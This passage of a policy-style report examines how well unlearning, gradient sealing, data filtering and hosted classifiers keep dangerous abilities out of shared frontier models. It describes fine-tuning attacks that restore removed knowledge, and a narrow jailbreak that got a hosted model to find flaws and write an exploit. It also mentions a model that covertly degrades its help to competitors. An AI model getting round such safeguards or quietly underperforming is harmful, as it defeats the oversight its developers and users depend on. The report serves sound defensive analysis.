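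TamperBench measures whether models can be made to comply with harmful requests, and it tested only refusal-based safeguards. It therefore can't show how RMU or other unlearning methods would have ranked, but its results are strong evidence against relying on refusals once the weights have been released. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) conclude in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that current safeguards for open-weight models do not eliminate the harmful knowledge learned in pretraining.

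Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also say in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that unlearning can make models substantially safer, though it impairs some good uses, and that nobody has yet found a robust way to make it survive harmful fine-tuning. They report that OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models adversarially and found that the results stayed below its threshold for high capability. Sharing a model only if the fully restored version would be acceptable is a sensible rule for a holder, but under that rule unlearning only adds a margin of safety and doesn't make an unacceptable model shareable.

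### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation may remove an ability that has only been hidden. In the Korean experiment, Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. This model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model had also learned to give the same outputs, but it had started from weights already trained on Korean.

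In practice, a model's holder has no teacher model that completely lacks the unwanted ability, so the researchers next used models they had put through three ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU. They distilled each into a new model of the same design with random starting weights. The new model learns only from the teacher's outputs, so if those outputs reveal no Korean, it can't pick up the Korean left in the teacher's weights.

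In every case the students resisted relearning much better than the unlearned teachers they had copied, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A student's quality depends on its teacher. In the arithmetic test, a method called MaxEnt, which trains the model to be maximally uncertain on unwanted questions, produced a teacher that got 80% of addition and subtraction questions right and 1.3% of multiplication and division questions. The teacher produced by RMU scored 62% and 6.8%. Its student gained less protection against relearning, and a recipient would also get a model worse at the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep.

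Training a student from nothing is expensive. To save some of the computing, Lee and colleagues developed a variant called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

N is random noise, and β sets its strength. At α = 0, the weights stay as they were. As α rises towards 1, less of the old model is left. The developers then repair the damaged model by distilling the unlearned model into it, which restores the abilities that the unlearned model still shows. Damaging the model more gives more protection but requires more repair work.

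At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the protection of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much computing. It also required labels on only 0.01% of the original training data, whereas filtering requires the developer to sort all of it. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the computing would be roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company could afford this for a model it meant to give to dozens of governments, but would be unlikely to do it for each new release.

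A holder that already plans to distil a smaller version for sharing could get most of this benefit with little extra work by applying unlearning to the teacher first. The student would be weaker in all areas and, if the unlearning works, much weaker in the chosen field.

It is uncertain how well the method would work on large models. Frontier models have thousands of times as many weights as those in the language experiment. Korean is also easy to separate from English, while dangerous virology shares most of its vocabulary and ideas with ordinary virology. The researchers did find that UNDO strengthened unlearning on WMDP, which is closer to the real problem. But even if the method removed a subject perfectly, a recipient could still teach it to the model again, as with Evo 2.

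### Sealing a model against a new skill

In September 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues published a method meant to make it harder to restore removed abilities through fine-tuning. It builds on the observation that unlearning controls a model's current outputs, while fine-tuning depends on how the weights would change with further training.

A toy case from their paper shows the difference. Take a network whose score on a forbidden task is w × u, and set w to 0, so the score is 0 for any u. An attacker then trains the network towards a score of 1, with a step size of 0.1. If u is 1, the first step raises w to 0.1 and the score to 0.1. If u is 0.1, the first step raises w to 0.01 and the score to 0.001. The two networks gave identical answers before the attack, but the same training step raised the first one's score a hundred times as much.

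Language models contain many small units called gates, which decide how much of a signal to pass on. In the models that the researchers sealed, a gate with input u passes on:

φ(u) = u ÷ (1 + e^(−u))

During training, a gate's own weights change in proportion to the slope of this curve at u. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 and about −0.05 at u = −4, so the weights of a gate held at −4 change about a tenth as much in response to the same error. The researchers' method, gradient sealing, is meant to hold the right gates near u = −4.

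The developers first train a throwaway copy on a sample of the forbidden subject and note which gates rise. They then go back to the original weights and train those with three aims at once:

L = L_suppress + λ_s × L_seal + λ_r × L_retain

The first term discourages forbidden answers, and the last preserves ordinary ability. L_seal is the average of max(0, u − τ)² over the chosen gates, where τ is a threshold such as −4. Gates below the threshold add nothing to L_seal, and the penalty grows quickly for gates above it.

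The researchers tried the method on WMDP, which tests knowledge the model already had, and on facts about invented authors that the model had never seen. In both tests, the attacker trained on different texts than the defender had used. The WMDP rows below show the percentage of questions answered correctly. The other rows show, on a scale of 0 to 100, how much of the forbidden answers the model could reproduce. Lower is better in every row.

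| Test after the attack | No safeguard | RMU | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, Zephyr-7B | 65.4 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| WMDP cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B | 43.8 | 32.5 | 30.2 |
| Invented authors, Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 16.2 | 12.4 |
| Invented authors, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| Invented authors, Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 26.5 | 21.8 |
| Invented authors, Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

Li, Wang and colleagues claim stronger resistance than earlier unlearning methods, and sealing comes first or second in most of their comparisons, but the margins are often small. On WMDP biology, sealing beat RMU by less than one point, and RMU was slightly ahead on the two other measures they used for that test. On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model they tried, sealing gave no protection against new texts. It cut the score to 45.1 when the defender had trained on the same texts the attacker would use,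 but no real holder could count on that overlap.

Attack training also largely undoes the seal. When a Qwen3.5-2B model processed forbidden material, its selected gates sat at −4 or below 0.4% of the time before sealing and 3.3% after. Ten passes of attack training brought this back down to 0.6%. Over those passes, the sealed model's score on the forbidden facts rose 2.0 points, from 3.4 to 5.4, while the unprotected model's rose 0.9, from 6.0 to 6.9. The sealed model finished lower because it started lower, not because it learned more slowly.

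One reason may be that fine-tuning has many routes through a network. In an earlier test, the researchers blocked all learning through the 10% of channels in each layer that a trial run had identified as most involved in learning the forbidden facts. The model still learned about three quarters as much as before. Most of these detailed measurements come from single runs, and the researchers' claims cover only practical fine-tuning, not retraining by a recipient with unlimited computing power. The work is an interesting first attempt at a hard problem, but a holder couldn't yet base a decision on it.

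### When the recipient means no harm

The attacks described so far involve someone who wants the dangerous ability. An honest recipient can also weaken a limit without noticing, while using the weights for their intended purpose.

Suppose a health ministry fine-tunes a model on thousands of conversations in which a nurse asks a question and gets a full answer. The training rewards the model only for reproducing those answers, not for continuing to refuse dangerous questions, so it can weaken the model's refusals if that makes the answers slightly better. Because the examples contain no refusals, the model may also learn to answer every question.

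Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data raised models' harmfulness scores while barely reducing their abilities. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. Because the team picked the settings that did the most damage, 0.35 is closer to the worst case for an honest ministry than to the expected result. With CRL the average was 0.26, so the safeguard gave some protection against accidents, though it gave none against malicious attackers.

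Hidden knowledge can come back in a similar way. Li, Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary fine-tuning revived material that a model had apparently forgotten, plausibly because dangerous and harmless answers draw on the same biology. If the ministry trains its model on virology textbooks to help with vaccination campaigns, the training may restore some of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

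The only direct test of harmless training on sealed models is mildly encouraging. Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three sealed models on economics. All three ended with almost the same error on new economics texts as the unprotected models, so sealing had not stopped them from learning something useful. The researchers then attacked one of the three, Qwen3.5-2B, which ended at 5.1 on the forbidden facts, compared with 6.5 for an unprotected model treated the same way. But economics has little in common with the invented authors, whereas a hospital's training data would be much closer to the biology that a holder wanted to keep out.

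Cloud providers that fine-tune models for their customers can add safety examples to the customer's data, or restore the model's refusals afterwards. A holder that has given the weights away can't do either. It could give the recipient the safety examples and a test to run after each round of training. An honest ministry would have reason to use them, since it doesn't want the AI assistant its nurses use to explain how to make a toxin. If the ministry doesn't use them and passes its adapted model to hospitals and universities, they will be using a version that the holder never tested.

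## Leaving dangerous material out of training

Data filtering is meant to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material, so that fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to bring back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using language models with 6.9 billion weights. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained one model on ordinary text and others on the same text without material related to biological weapons.

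### How the filter sorts 400 million documents

The main training text was about 410 million English web documents, or 500 billion tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often a whole word, that a language model reads or predicts in one step. A shorter final stage added 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including scientific papers and encyclopedia articles.

The team defined what to remove using 24,453 papers that the makers of the WMDP test had collected on the subjects of its biology questions. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to list scientific terms from 15,231 of these papers that were unlikely to appear in general writing. They then dropped terms also common in harmless biology papers, which left 6,178.

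The first stage of the filter looks for these terms. A document with fewer than two goes straight into the training text, as more than 91% of the web documents did. In the second stage, a classifier, which is a small language model, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each passage is to be hazardous. It discards a document if any passage scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This low threshold removed 5% of the final-stage documents, compared with about 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

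The team's "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the documents used in the final stage of training. The "weak" filter treats the web documents the same way but uses the classifier for the final-stage documents. Even running both the term check and the classifier on all the text added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

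Keyword filtering is crude. In one test, a keyword list caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms include "inactivated vaccine", "virological surveillance" and the name of a virus that kills poultry. A bulletin about an outbreak on chicken farms could easily contain two of these terms, and a farm ministry would want a model trained on it.

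The experiment also used only English web text. An excluded state would often want a model that works in its own languages, and the developer would then need filters that recognise hazardous material in all of them. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering is difficult partly because internet text is in many languages.

### Scores on hazardous and ordinary tests

WMDP's multiple-choice format lets a model score well without knowing much biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The team therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the list of choices and had the model rate each possible answer separately. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

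| Test (% correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |

When the answer options were hidden, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. When the options were shown, the strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, and the weak filter removed half. Scores on ordinary tests barely fell, and one rose. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable result from Anthropic. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut the model's score on a test of harmful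 abilities by 33% relative to guessing and preserved its useful abilities.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had little hazardous knowledge for filtering to remove. Even the unfiltered one answered only 53% of the full set of WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size. A frontier model reasons far better and might work out some of the missing material from the biology it learned. Evo 2, similarly, could make some predictions about viruses that its developers had left out of its training data.

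### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The team next tried to teach the filtered models the material they had missed by fine-tuning them on the WMDP papers. The training ran for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The longest comparable attack in ten earlier studies ran for 3,000 steps.

For comparison, the team gave the unfiltered model a safeguard called circuit breaking, which, like RMU, trains a finished model to produce scrambled activations in response to hazardous text. The team reports that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Another attack, which altered the filtered models' activations instead of their weights, was more effective. It raised their scores when the answer options were shown but not when they were hidden, and the team suspects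 that it made the models better at guessing.

Filtering also remained effective after harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A ministry that adapts a filtered model to its own forms and languages is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, unless its documents contain it.

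Filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The team took 1,000 abstracts of hazardous papers and had another model write a difficult question about each. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the models were both fine-tuned and given the abstracts.

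This weakness is less serious than it sounds, because someone who has found the right paper already has the answer. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about models with search tools, which a person could use directly. The test doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine fifty papers into a workable plan, which would help much more than reading one abstract.

The ability to supply missing material in a prompt helps honest recipients. A public health institute facing an outbreak could put its virology papers in the prompt and get useful help, even though the developer had left virology out of training. Circuit breaking would prevent this, so a holder has to decide whether it is more worried about misuse through prompts or about leaving the institute without help.

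Filtering seems to work for facts but not for general tendencies. The team also tested small models whose developers had removed toxic and harmful text. These models resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than unfiltered ones, and they were more likely to give harmful answers after a prompt containing several examples. This may be because a model needs little specific knowledge to be rude or compliant, but it can't easily invent the details of a laboratory method. A filtered model may therefore comply with a request for help with a weapon but give poor help. That is still better protection than the refusals that failed in TamperBench, because compliance is easy to restore.

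The team also trained models on false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions.

### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard each one in full. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) points out that models can learn a subject from fragments scattered through other text. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but it picked up some basic French from the occasional French quotations in them. A document filter would have to discard a lot of harmless text to catch every such fragment.

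Rathi and Radford instead label each token as hazardous or not. Training then ignores the error on the hazardous ones:

L = −Σ_t m_t × log p(x_t | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual token x_t, and m_t is 1 for an ordinary token and 0 for a hazardous one. The model still processes the hazardous tokens as context, but it isn't trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never processes them.

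One study tested filtering on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, which were too small to have dangerous abilities. It used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material and tried to remove medical ability while preserving ability in biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering out individual tokens preserved more ability in biology than filtering out whole documents. The largest token-filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

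Rathi and Radford measured the loss of medical ability by how much computing it would take to train an unfiltered model that was equally poor at medicine. For the largest models, this was about one thirtieth as much as the document-filtered model used and less than one seven-thousandth as much as the token-filtered model used. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for using filtering on frontier models.

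The 7,000-fold figure compares two models trained from scratch, so it doesn't measure the effort needed to recover the missing knowledge. A recipient would start from a finished model that already reads and reasons well, and would only need to teach it one subject. Rathi and Radford report that leaving the material out made the model ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method did, which is much less impressive than 7,000 but still useful.

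Token filtering most clearly benefits the recipient, whose model loses less of the neighbouring science. That benefit still depends on what the developer chooses to filter. The experiment made models nearly useless at medicine, as intended, but a health ministry would want a model that is good at medicine.

### Storing knowledge where developers can delete it

A company that wants a full model for itself and a filtered one to share has to train two models, at roughly twice the cost. Researchers have been looking for a way to get both from a single training run.

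Their approach, gradient routing, reserves some of the weights for the risky subject. When the training text is hazardous, the developers change only the reserved weights:

change in θ_reserved = −η × ∂L/∂θ_reserved
change in θ_general = 0

Here η is the learning rate, and ∂L/∂θ is the slope of the error with respect to the weights. After training, the developers can delete the reserved weights and share the rest. If the method works, the deletion removes most of the hazardous knowledge.

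*Gradient Routing* (2024) reports an early test on a model with 700 million weights. The researchers chose 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", and directed what the model learned from them to a small set of units in its first eight layers. After they deleted those units and retrained the model on some virology text, its prediction error was still 0.182 higher than before on hazardous biology, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text.

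Routing could also tolerate incomplete labels better than filtering does. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that unlabelled hazardous examples mainly changed the reserved weights, probably because those weights already handled the subject. Deleting the reserved weights would then also remove much of what the model had learned from the missed documents.

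The most developed version is Gradient Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic describe in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). GRAM puts each category of dangerous knowledge into its own module, which the developer can switch on or off. The researchers tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights and found evidence that one GRAM model could replace several models, each trained with a different category filtered out. A holder could give one state a model without the virology module and give a close ally the full model.

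GRAM is far from ready for that use. Anthropic has not applied it to its Claude models or tested it at frontier scale, and the experiments measured how well models predict text rather than their performance on real tasks. The company also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Cyber skills are probably hard to separate, because finding a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as writing the program.

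According to a press release from AE Studio (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the research in July as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. AE Studio has an obvious interest in publicizing this, but the report suggests that at least one company with a closed frontier model takes the idea seriously.

Even perfect deletion would only produce something like a model trained on filtered data, which a recipient could attack in the same way.

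### What recovery would cost a government

Engineers estimate the computing needed for training with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For each token, the model needs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, and training needs about four more to work out how to change the weights. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on a model with 6.86 billion weights:

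6 × 6.86 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

One modern chip, at an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish the attack in about nine hours. The actual attack took 34 chip-hours, so the assumed speed is too high for a small fine-tuning run. A government could still easily supply 34 chip-hours.

The same formula gives the cost of more determined attempts.

| What the recipient does | Operations | Chip-hours at the assumed speed |
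|---|---|---|
| Repeats the attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 |
| Uses ten times as much text | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 90 |
| Trains on as much text as the strong filter removed | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1,300 |
| Repeats the original attack on a model with a trillion weights | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1,300 |

The third row assumes that the removed documents were of average length, for a total of about 47 billion tokens. At the assumed speed, 16 chips could process them in three and a half days. The trillion-weight model would need a larger cluster to fit in memory, but with enough chips the run would be short. All four attempts use less than 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a report. The first attempt could be repeated nearly 800 times within that limit.

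O'Brien and colleagues did not run their attack long enough to find where the filter's protection ends, so these figures don't show what a successful attack would cost. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost.

Good data is probably harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and collecting truly dangerous material would take more expertise. That could stop an individual, but a state with a virology institute already employs people who know which papers matter. It may also have unpublished results that no developer could have included in a test. The filter's effect lasted through 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence of what such a state could do with the model.

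A contract would add little protection. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence prohibited it.

### Whom the filter would still stop

Besides the recipient government, a holder has to worry about employees who could copy the file, criminal groups that could steal it, and universities that received it legitimately but could leave it on an open server. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of actor by their skill and equipment. The right-hand column applies the results above to each.

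| Actor | Skill and equipment | What a filter probably does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | They run the model and use published tricks, but don't change the weights | Leaves them with a poor source of hazardous knowledge, unless they supply the documents themselves |
| Skilled developers | They have one machine and public fine-tuning tools | Makes them find and prepare suitable data |
| Professional teams | They can retrain all the weights and build systems around the model | Delays them |
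| Well-resourced actors, including many states | They have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's | Very little |

The protection in the first two rows could disappear if a more capable group restored the knowledge and published the result. Tse and colleagues stress this risk because an ordinary user can download a modified model as easily as the original. Coding agents are also making the rows less distinct, as the weekend experiment on Evo 2 suggested. Sharing with a few governments has an advantage over open release because far fewer people would have the file and most governments would have no reason to publish a more dangerous version.

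How much danger a shared model adds also depends on what each actor can get elsewhere:

added ability = ability with the shared model, after any changes − ability without it

A state that already has experienced virologists would gain very little by restoring textbook virology to a shared model, because it can read the same papers as the model's developers and download an unfiltered open-weight model. An individual without training starts with much less, so a strong unfiltered model could add more. Filtering therefore protects more against untrained individuals than against such states.

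That argument works best when the shared model is no stronger than those already available. A version worth accepting would be stronger, and with the missing biology restored, it might help a state in ways that no other available model could. The help may make little difference if the state lacks laboratory skill or materials, but the gain could be large if it has a good laboratory and few experts. Filtering would not reliably prevent that gain.

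The reply is weaker for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report evidence from AI companies that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. The likely misuser may be a government, which needs no laboratory for a cyberattack, and the knowledge is hard to filter out without making the model worse at programming. A holder worried about a particular government's hackers shouldn't rely on filtering to deny them a strong model.

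### Testing before release

Tse and colleagues propose a framework for deciding whether a strong open-weight model is safe to release. It is a joint project of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3. The framework starts from the principle that evaluators should judge a model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced actor could make from it.

Before training, the developer estimates how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. The framework cites evidence that this difference grows with model size. Once the model is finished, evaluators with full access to the weights attack it by fine-tuning it, editing it, compressing it or merging it with other models. They then compare the result with existing tools and models to find out how much danger the release would add. If the developer later changes the training data or methods,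 or adds tools, it tests the affected parts again.

The results put the model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, even a maliciously modified version would pose an acceptable risk, and the developer can release the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer can release in stages, limit the weights to approved users or offer hosted access while it continues testing.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

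The framework calls data filtering one of the most durable defences for open weights. It recommends combining filtering with other safeguards because a filtered model can still use dangerous information in a prompt.

The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered hosted access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time, but once the weights were public, anyone could download a model capable of the Firefox attacks that Epoch AI found.

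The framework also leaves developers to judge how much computing power and data to use in the simulated attacks, and asks them to weigh a model's abilities against the recipient society's capacity to cope with harm. A holder sharing a model with a state could be more specific by estimating how much computing power that state could use and attacking the model with at least as much. For a 7-billion-weight model, that might mean the 1.9 × 10²¹ operations in the table rather than the 1.3 × 10¹⁹ in *Deep Ignorance*. The evaluators would also need experts to choose the data, and could never be sure that it was as good as the state's own.

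Judging a model's danger against what is already available makes the standard depend on the least cautious developer. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. After that, a version that a holder refused to share last year may add almost no danger this year, and the holder could reasonably share it. But Tse and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looked acceptable on its own. A holder that promises a state regular updates would face that problem with each update.

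## Limited versions that the provider keeps running

A holder can avoid the problem of fine-tuning by offering hosted access instead of the weights. The model keeps all its abilities, and the limits come mainly from separate filters. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for chosen organisations. The versions differed only in their safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred foreigners from using either.

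### How the filter works

The main safeguard is a classifier like the one that sorted training documents in *Deep Ignorance*, but this one reads each request and the model's answer. If its score is above the threshold, the provider's system blocks the answer or passes the request to a weaker model.

A provider that filters requests has to balance missing harmful ones against blocking honest ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest blocks 999 honest requests. If the provider lowers the threshold to catch 99, and the false alarm rate rises to 5%, the filter blocks 4,995 honest requests.

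Developers can change such a filter without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what to allow, made new training examples to match, retrained the classifier on them and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Since every request goes through the provider's system, a new filter can reach all users without them installing anything.

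### One model with two sets of limits

At launch, Anthropic passed most Fable 5 requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and told the user when this happened. It did the same with requests that looked like attempts to copy the model by distillation. More than 95% of sessions had no such switch, and in those Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. A ministry that wanted translation or ordinary programming would therefore get frontier performance, which a smaller or older version wouldn't provide.

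The biology filter was especially broad. Anthropic had found that its new models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, even though they had not been trained for the task. Because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, the company blocked nearly the whole subject until it could filter more precisely.

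Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity filters lifted, to members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had already shared Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters lifted but the cybersecurity ones still in place. GRAM is meant to allow this kind of selective access by removing parts of the weights, but a provider that hosts the model can already offer it by changing the filters.

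The arrangement works only while Anthropic runs the model. A state that received Fable 5's weights would in effect receive Mythos 5.

Hosted users also have to accept conditions that they could avoid if they had the weights. At launch, Anthropic kept all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. It has since begun offering eligible business customers ways to avoid this. A tax office or defence ministry might still hesitate to send its files to a foreign company.

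Another limit was hidden from users. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Fable 5 would become less effective, without switching to another model, when used to develop competing AI models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Few ministries would run into it, but a state building its own language model might, and would have trouble telling a deliberate limit from an ordinary mistake.

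### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

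Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its top AI models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws covering technology that a hostile country's military intelligence could use, but did not explain why these models needed restricting, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

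Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

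Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak mattered much. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit. The company called the jailbreak narrow because it opened up one kind of task, whereas a universal jailbreak would open up a whole class of harmful tasks. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that made narrow ones grounds for recall would stop nearly all new releases.

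Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its comparison with other models is relevant because getting help from Fable 5 adds little danger if a free or weaker model gives the same help. Tse and colleagues use the same test for open-weight releases. But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and someone who had got past the filter once might find a more useful way past it. External testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial.

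The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. The June case would score low on at least the first two criteria, by the company's account.

### The repair

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so the technical evidence alone may not explain that decision.

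Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on how it released these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the restrictions back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. A company that had given away the weights could not have promised to report malicious activity, because it would not be able to see how people used the model.

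Anthropic later loosened the filters. In August, it cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes further changes in September, when the company released an improved model, again in two versions. The new cybersecurity filters produced 60% fewer false alarms, partly because Anthropic now let the public version look for software flaws.

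| Request | Fable 5 at launch in June | Fable 5.1 in September |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a laboratory result or teach basic biology | Usually passed to Opus 4.8 | Usually answered |
| Help with virology or drug development | Passed to Opus 4.8 | Passed to an Opus model |
| Find flaws in a program's source code | Passed to Opus 4.8 | Answered |
| Write code that exploits a flaw | Passed to Opus 4.8 | Passed to an Opus model |

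A clinic gained a lot from these changes, but a public health institute studying a new virus would still get the weaker model unless Anthropic admitted it to a special programme. Evo 2 and unlearned models have a gap in the same area, though here Anthropic can close it for one institute without changing what anyone else receives.

### What stayed restricted for Mythos 5

Some reports from the end of June describe Mythos 5 as fully restored, while others describe it as limited to American organisations. The disagreement comes mostly from confusing the export rule with Anthropic's own list of users.

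On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Baran (2026) in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

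Access remained narrow after the formal ban ended. On 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still working with the US government on admitting others at home and abroad. On 1 September, it described access to the successor, Mythos 5.1, in almost the same terms. Foreign organisations were therefore still waiting for Anthropic and the US government to decide on their access.

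One ally affected was the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* cites a Financial Times report from early June that Anthropic had granted ENISA access to Mythos Preview. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that ENISA had lost access by 19 June, while some early users, such as Cisco, kept the preview version. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

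TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA* puts the wait at five months, counting from the April announcement of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the wait for that version was three months. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch. By then, the EU's AI Act allowed the European Commission to request access to models that could pose a systemic risk, a legal power that most excluded states lack. Access for testing helps a regulator understand the danger, but it doesn't by itself let hospitals or electricity companies use the model to check their own software.

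### OpenAI's version for one field

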